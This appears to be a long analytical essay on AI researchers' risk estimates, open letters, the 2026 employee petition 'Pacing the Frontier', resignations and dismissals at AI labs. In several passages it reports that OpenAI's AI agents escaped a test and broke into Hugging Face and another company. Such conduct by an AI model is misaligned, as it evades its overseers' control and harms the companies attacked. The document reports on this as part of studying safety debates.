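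Academics and industry researchers often gave similar answers. In the AI Impacts survey, both groups' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. In the London survey, though, researchers at companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's industry participants were also slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale), but only about 18 people from industry took part.

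"Industry" is also a much wider group than frontier developers. It includes people who improve online shopping or teach cars to recognise pedestrians, and none of these four surveys reports separate results for the companies that build the most capable models. Employees of those companies might worry more than outsiders because they can see unreleased systems, or less because they may own shares in their employer. An average for all industry researchers doesn't show which effect is stronger.

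Safety specialists give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But people usually enter this field because they are already worried, and the organisers chose whom to invite, so an engineer learns little from hearing that safety leaders are alarmed. The spread of their answers is more informative, because even in this group the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

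Specialists can also misjudge one another. One specialist predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disastrous failure to solve the technical problems at more than 10%. When 19 such researchers later answered a similar question, 11 of them (58%) gave a chance that high.

A few safety specialists in a general survey affect the results less. Safety researchers made up 9% of Field's sample. Even if all of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, about 75% of the other participants must have agreed too.

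### Changes over time

All of these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so they don't show whether it made researchers more worried. Researchers did not become more worried after the last great surprise in AI, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts surveyed them in the summer of 2022, before both releases, and again in October 2023. In those 14 months, the date by which researchers expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The later survey covered more conferences, but respondents who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as the others.

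The attack may have had more influence than ChatGPT, because it showed AI misbehaving and not just becoming more capable. To measure its effect, a new survey would have to repeat an earlier question word for word, because wording affects the answers. In 2023, 41% of researchers were worried when asked about the next 100 years, compared with 51% when asked about loss of control.

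## Open letters signed by AI experts, 2015 to 2025

Researchers answer surveys in private, but colleagues, rival companies and politicians can see who has signed an open letter. Between 2015 and 2025, AI experts signed five widely reported statements about how to manage AI and its risks. The Future of Life Institute organised four, and the Center for AI Safety organised the one from May 2023.

| Date | Statement | What it asked for | Signatures |
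|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on robust and beneficial AI | More research on keeping AI safe and useful | 11,251 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Support for 23 principles | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hundreds at its release |
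| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 by 2026 |

Anyone could sign the Institute's statements online, so the number of signatures is a better measure of publicity than of expert opinion. Looking at which experts signed and what they did next is more useful.

### A research agenda and a set of principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Its signatories included DeepMind's three founders, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Elon Musk.

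Within a week of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, writes that seeing so many researchers agree moved Musk to give the money. By July the Institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to receive about $7 million. Some planned to study how an AI system could learn people's preferences by watching them. Kumar was writing for the Institute, which ran the programme, and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, so he might have given the money anyway. Still, Musk mentioned the researchers' support when he announced the gift, and the letter probably affected at least its timing. Some academics changed their routine practice as a result, but the letter did not ask companies to give anything up.

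Two years later the Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss limits on genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted a list of principles, revised it after surveying the participants, discussed it in small groups and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 that remained, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI systems that could rapidly improve themselves should be under strict controls.

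The high level of agreement depended partly on who was invited. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, the researcher Bill Hibbard complained that neither he nor two colleagues who had argued for openness about advanced AI systems had been invited. People who signed could also have serious doubts. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed that nobody should assume a limit on what AI will be able to do, but worried that this principle would distract from job losses and terrorism.

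California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, and OpenAI's charter of that year warned against a competitive race that left no time for safety. In its 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute repeated the principle that advanced AI should be managed with appropriate care and said that developers were not doing this. In September 2026, the Institute was still calling for limits on AI that improves itself (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

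### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, which would use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

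No pause followed the letter. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and within a year of the letter Google and Anthropic had both released models that they said outperformed GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as a concession to it.

For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

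They signed to get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and believed they had slowed down, but he admitted that nobody could know. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to keep to it. This is the problem of mutual assurance from the game between Larch and Alder. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not propose a way to verify it.

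Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain their views. But the interviews show that a reader who assumed every signatory wanted a pause would have overestimated support for one. An open letter can correct the false belief that few experts are worried while still misleading readers about what those experts want.

### One sentence about extinction

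Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for much less than the pause letter. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading labs, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the new statement, along with Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

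The organisers said people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and they hoped to make this easier. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on LessWrong, described the goal as bringing extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

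Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union address in September 2023, where she also proposed an international panel of AI experts modelled on the one for climate change. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it when he announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models.

The statement did not noticeably change what researchers believed. When AI Impacts surveyed them five months later, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2022. But the organisers mainly wanted worried people to speak publicly, which people could do without changing their estimates. They had less success getting AI company staff to do so. Three years later, most of the people from AI labs who discussed extinction in Palisade's interviews had already left their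 jobs.

### Why the effects of the 2023 letters are hard to isolate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about a week before the date on the pause letter. In early May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the White House summoned the heads of the leading AI companies. Altman testified to the US Senate two weeks later. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, six days before the one-sentence statement came out. Britain then announced a global summit on AI safety, held in November.

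Each of these events could have influenced the same officials. In April, before the May statement existed, the British government had already announced the taskforce that grew into its AI Safety Institute. Sunak found the statement useful enough to quote when explaining the policy, but he might well have pursued the policy without it. The pause letter, whose signatories had hoped to attract regulators, may also have contributed to the summit and the institute.

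*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused both the rush of investment in AI and the growing concern about extinction. If so, the letters partly resulted from the attention that people credit them with creating. To separate the letters' effect from ChatGPT's, researchers would need to compare groups such as officials in similar countries who did and did not hear about the statement, but the news reached all of them at once.

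### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 returned to making a demand by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

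The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. Harry, Bannon and Rice add no technical knowledge, but their signatures show politicians that they can support the demand without joining one party's cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The three company heads who had signed the sentence about extinction did not sign this letter.

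Within a year, some legislators had taken up the demand. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. These were public statements and proposals, and developers kept building more capable models.

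Miotti, who runs ControlAI, cites the letter as a sign of political momentum. But he says Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is what got lawmakers' attention, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. After another warning in 2026, from Meta's head of AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak out before Congress regulated the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

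### Breadth against demand

A mildly worded letter attracts more signatories, but each signature then reveals less about the signer's views. The 2015 letter was compatible with almost any view of catastrophic risk. It was signed by LeCun, who became perhaps the best-known critic of extinction warnings, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone unless development stops. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also signed, and in 2023 told the New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

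Organisers of an open letter can soften its claim about the danger or its demands. The Statement on AI Risk made an alarming claim and no specific demand. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. A company head who signed it acknowledged that the technology might be extremely dangerous but did not commit to stop building it. *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing 'risk of extinction'*, from the trade site Telecoms.com, described the sentiment as hard to argue with but of little practical use.

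The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence both asked for restraint, and the heads of the leading developers signed neither. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence could be read in more than one way. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. People who wanted superintelligence never to be built could also sign it.

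None of the five statements used a conditional promise, which might have eased the trade-off. Each company would promise to stop training larger models once all the others on a named list had promised the same. No company would have to stop until the last one signed, so a company that feared losing ground could sign early. The companies would still need a way to check on one another, but four or five such signatures would be much better evidence that they were going to hold back than 134,015 names on a petition.

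### Warnings that recruited builders

Some people who took the danger seriously responded by starting AI companies. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the letter of January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* notes that Musk also signed the pause letter and then began competing with his own lab, xAI. He had registered the company in Nevada the same month as the letter.

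The founders of DeepMind, which began in 2010, were already interested in the danger of AI. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered virus. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round. He had hoped to steer such companies towards safety, but told Semafor in 2023 that he thought he had failed.

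Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, which became public through a lawsuit, he said that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to solve them. Musk said at xAI's launch in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build a safer version.

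All of them assumed that others would build powerful AI anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if existing companies build it first, and 10% if a new founder does. If the founder has a 30% chance of winning the race, starting the company lowers the overall risk to 17%. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that raises both risks by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%, the overall risk rises to about 21%, and the founder has made things worse despite being more careful than everyone else. In this example, starting the company helps only if the extra competition raises the risks by less than about 18%. Founders are also tempted to overrate how careful they are.

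It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the race. Legg and Hassabis were already ambitious AI researchers, and Google and Facebook were investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. Without the warnings, other people with less interest in safety might have led a similar race. But OpenAI released the product that set off the current competition, and its founders had given the danger of AI as a reason for starting OpenAI. Persuading someone that AI is extremely dangerous can therefore increase the danger if that person also believes that nobody can stop its development. Campaigns that warn talented engineers also need to offer them something to do other than build AI.

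### Warnings as marketing

On the day the May 2023 statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world might sound powerful enough to be worth buying. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2023 *Nature* editorial arguing that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that many of the people raising the alarm were also investing heavily in AI companies.

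Other critics think the executives want regulation that suits them. Altman had said the makers of the largest models should need a government licence, which an established company could get more easily than a newcomer. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the industry's regulators. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

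The charge came up again in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers called for a slower pace and the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House had a different complaint. They called the Future of Life Institute's work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, TAG24 reported in March 2026.

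Defenders of the warnings point out that some signatories, such as Bengio and Russell, had no AI products to sell, and that Hinton gave up a job at Google. Professors can gain attention and research money from a frightening problem, but this is a weaker motive than a stake in a frontier developer.

Legg's interview and Altman's email are also hard to explain as advertising. DeepMind had no product to promote in 2011, and Altman was writing privately to someone who already agreed with him, months before OpenAI existed. These statements suggest the concern was sincere at the time, though they can't show why the same people speak about it now. Altman's public tone became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and in November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. If talk of extinction were good for business, more of the industry would probably have taken it up, but Huang and Mark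 Zuckerberg of Meta have mostly played down the danger.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the surge in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can assess the argument without trusting its source.

The industry's record on regulation doesn't clearly support either version of the objection. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out small rivals had little reason to oppose a bill that exempted most of them. However, a company can support licensing and still oppose liability for disasters. In 2025 Anthropic supported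 a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Its support could reflect real concern, or a preference for rules it already followed.

Executives' self-interest is still a good reason to discount what they say, especially when they sign a sentence that requires nothing of them. But it is a much weaker reason to reject the warning itself, because scientists outside the companies signed the same sentence.

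## Petitions, resignations and dismissals inside AI companies

Employees of frontier AI developers know the newest models at first hand, whereas most scientists who sign open letters have never worked on them. Executives who sign the letters have a company to promote, while employees have less to gain from publicity and can lose their jobs for speaking out. Far more employees spoke out in 2026 than in any earlier year.

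### Protests before the summer of 2026

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The signers made up fewer than 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Managers could grant the staff's request on their own, and giving up one small contract cost Google little. Google dropped the promise about weapons in February 2025.

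In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of AI companies published an open "right to warn" letter to the industry (Rodríguez, 2024). They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, and to let staff take concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and outside experts. None of the current OpenAI employees who signed gave their names. A 2025 California law protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, though the letter is only one of several possible reasons for it.

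In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. They argued that the pressure would work only if staff at each company did not know where the others stood, and they wanted to use the letter to share their positions. Within days, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

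### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and oversight "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI commentator thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stresses that the employees are asking for preparations, not yet for a slowdown.

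OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Dario Amodei signed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition.

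Management's support made Pacing the Frontier easier to sign but weaker as a protest. One of thezvi's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own bosses. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, and he returned within days. Pacing the Frontier instead tried to change the policy of a government that dislikes giving international bodies a say over important technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who had built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them.

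Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed. This reader wrote that policymakers know they can't tell which problems matter, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. A week after the petition appeared, Representative Josh Gottheimer's office released *STATEMENT* (2026), in which he endorsed the petition and called for mandatory rules.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, said the petition helped to establish common knowledge that the industry might need ways to coordinate. It showed that many people in the industry wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would ever use it. The signatories' comments on the petition's website contradicted one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that developers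 must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

### How many employees signed

On the evening the petition came out, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories from each of three companies with the number of employees that company had on LinkedIn.

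| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, partly because LinkedIn's counts rely on people's own profiles, which can be out of date. The figure for Google is the least reliable. thezvi treats the 10,219 as the staff of Google DeepMind, but the copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The 199 signatories would be less than 0.2% of the workforce of Google's parent company, which has well over 100,000 employees.

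The list also mixes researchers with recruiters and sales staff. Suppose only 1,500 of Anthropic's employees influence how the company trains and tests its models, and 400 of them signed. The relevant share would then be 27%, not 9.8%.

Senior people were more likely than others to sign the petition. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. The petition is therefore better evidence of the views of people who set research policy than of the views of ordinary staff. The only notable absence thezvi saw was SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI.

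When akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy. Others may have feared that a signature their employer welcomed in July would harm them later, or at their next job. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but a nervous colleague can't identify the signer and talk to them.

These shares are hard to compare with the committed minority of about 25% that was enough to change the name in Centola's experiment. The players who started that change repeated the new name in every round, and the others lost nothing by copying them. Employees sign a petition once, and signing isn't the behaviour that has to spread if AI development is to slow down. Fewer than 5% of Google's staff protested in 2018, and they got what they asked for because the decision belonged to managers who could agree without losing much.

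The signature counts show little sign of a cascade. The total had grown only to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that OpenAI's count had risen from 350 to 394 by October. If each new name had encouraged several more, the total should have climbed faster. But organisers usually collect names before they publish, so some of the growth may have happened before then.

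### The dispute over the petition's wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad the petition existed but thought it played down the danger. The petition's first sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though this is not guaranteed. Soares objected that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. Soares wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

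Soares also complained that the phrase "emerging risks" might make a reader think of the recent break-ins when a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. Soares would have preferred the petition to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

thezvi accepted that the wording was ambiguous and defended it for that reason. Someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still agree that the world should have a way to slow it down. The word "pace" also separated the petition from earlier calls for a pause. thezvi agreed with Soares that the petition ought to have been able to mention stopping, since the word "may" already softened the claim, but believed that doing so would have cost many signatures.

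For a request this modest, thezvi has the better argument, because the case for preparing a way to slow or stop AI development doesn't depend on whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 90%. But Soares is right that a politician reading the petition could not tell whether the people building AI were mildly uneasy or afraid for their lives. That became clear only when some of them spoke more plainly in September.

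### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September. Sources differ by a day because his posts are dated 9 September. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. In a post quoted in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic did understand them, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

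Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful. By November, Anthropic had sold shares to the public and many of its employees were millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Coxon knew how developers train their models and gave up money to speak, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing.

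The resignation post passed 115 million views within about a day, although it contained little that was new to AI researchers. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The public learned from the post that people who build AI fear it, and employees saw that someone could say so openly and be heard.

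Some of them then spoke under their own names while still employed, whereas most people Palisade interviewed had already left their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said the risk from present models was low and the worry was future AI that improves itself. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote of being "worried that AI will kill us all".

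This roughly fits Kuran's account of preference falsification, in which one visible act leads others to voice views they had kept quiet. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told The New York Times that people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist. However, Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all already signed Pacing the Frontier in July. The resignation made people who were already worried speak more bluntly, but there is less evidence that it persuaded anyone new. Similar statements from engineers who work on advertising or sales tools would have been better evidence that concern was spreading.

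Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic in February with a warning that the "world is in peril", but no comparable wave of statements followed. Financial Express called Sharma's message cryptic, whereas Coxon accused two companies by name. Coxon also spoke after the Hugging Face attack, when more people were ready to listen. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

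### The company heads call for a slower pace

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

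None of them set a speed limit. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). Suppose Larch, the imaginary AI company, had secretly planned to release a new model every four months and now releases one every five. Its chief executive could call this pacing, and so could a rival that had always planned on five months. Without a published baseline, outsiders could not tell which company had slowed down.

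A company that promises to slow down alongside its rivals also doesn't have to do anything until they act. Executives had a legal reason to hesitate too, because competition law might forbid companies from agreeing to pause, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in the Irish Times article. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did begin work on a shared standards body within days, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. On 14 September President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes".

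### The White House Accord

Fifteen days later Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they committed companies that build frontier models to four layers of checks:

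- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

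If the companies meet these dates, the Accord will change routine practice at firms whose leaders had shown little interest in slowing down. Even Huang and Zuckerberg could sign easily, because none of the four layers limits the pace of development. The employees' petition had asked for a way to slow the whole industry, but two months later the government and the companies agreed on better inspection of each company's work. At the signing, Trump described AI as a race with one winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

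### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

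The three dispute this. Balesni wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues give a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.
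- Balesni was seeking agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. Technical staff failed to remove this access when Wang asked them to. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

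They also deny leaking information to the press. Outsiders cannot check either account. Both may be partly true, because a company can have a sensible confidentiality rule and still enforce it more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is right. An engineer at OpenAI who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a worrying result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after work that involved outsiders or sensitive information. The engineer may not know which rule they broke. In Granovetter's terms, the engineer's threshold has risen. Clear rules would lower it, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to publish some. Signing a petition seems to have been much safer. Wang had signed Pacing the Frontier and coined the term "pacing", and OpenAI had endorsed the result.

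### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to release. He quoted Coxon's description of former colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice is more practical because employees who leave could work there, but he was also recruiting for it.

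The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, by contrast, aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in the week of Coxon's resignation and encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Suppose that finishing a safety test would delay an AI company called Larch's next model and cost it $60 million, and that replacing an engineer costs $2 million. If one engineer resigns in protest, Larch saves money by accepting the resignation and skipping the test. If 31 engineers announce that they will all leave unless Larch finishes the test, losing them would cost $62 million, so Larch does better by finishing it, and nobody has to leave. If the same 31 resign one by one over a year, Larch loses just as much but never has a financial reason to run the test.

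The engineers' plan works only if Larch believes they will leave. The threat is less credible if they would lose shares by leaving early, while employees who have already sold shares can afford to carry it out. The engineers also need to know how many of them would take part, which a petition or an anonymous poll could show.

A public resignation is better suited to reaching politicians and the public. But each person can do it only once, and someone who has left will know less about the company's models every month. Bengio's advice would also remove the people most likely to start the next protest inside the company. Employees who stay, however, risk dismissal. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed lost their influence over its safety work in a day.

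### Other explanations for the wave of warnings

The Hugging Face attack may have done more than any employee to change the debate, probably by speeding up a change that had already begun and giving employees an example they could discuss in public. OpenAI disclosed the attack a week before the petition, and staff at three developers gathered afterwards to discuss what to do. Coxon said the attack had added to his worries. But Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before the disclosure. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the commentator Andrew Curran also thought attitudes among acquaintances in the labs had begun to shift in June, because of what they saw in internal tests.

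Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics of earlier warnings had argued that talk of dangerous AI makes a company sound valuable. If so, staff at both companies had a financial motive to sign. The proportion of staff who signed was highest at these two companies, which fits this explanation. It fits a simpler one equally well, since Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI. Coxon lost shares, which counts against the financial explanation in his case. Investors may not have welcomed the warnings either. Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price on the day in November when Axios reported new fears among its staff, although a single day's fall could have had other causes.

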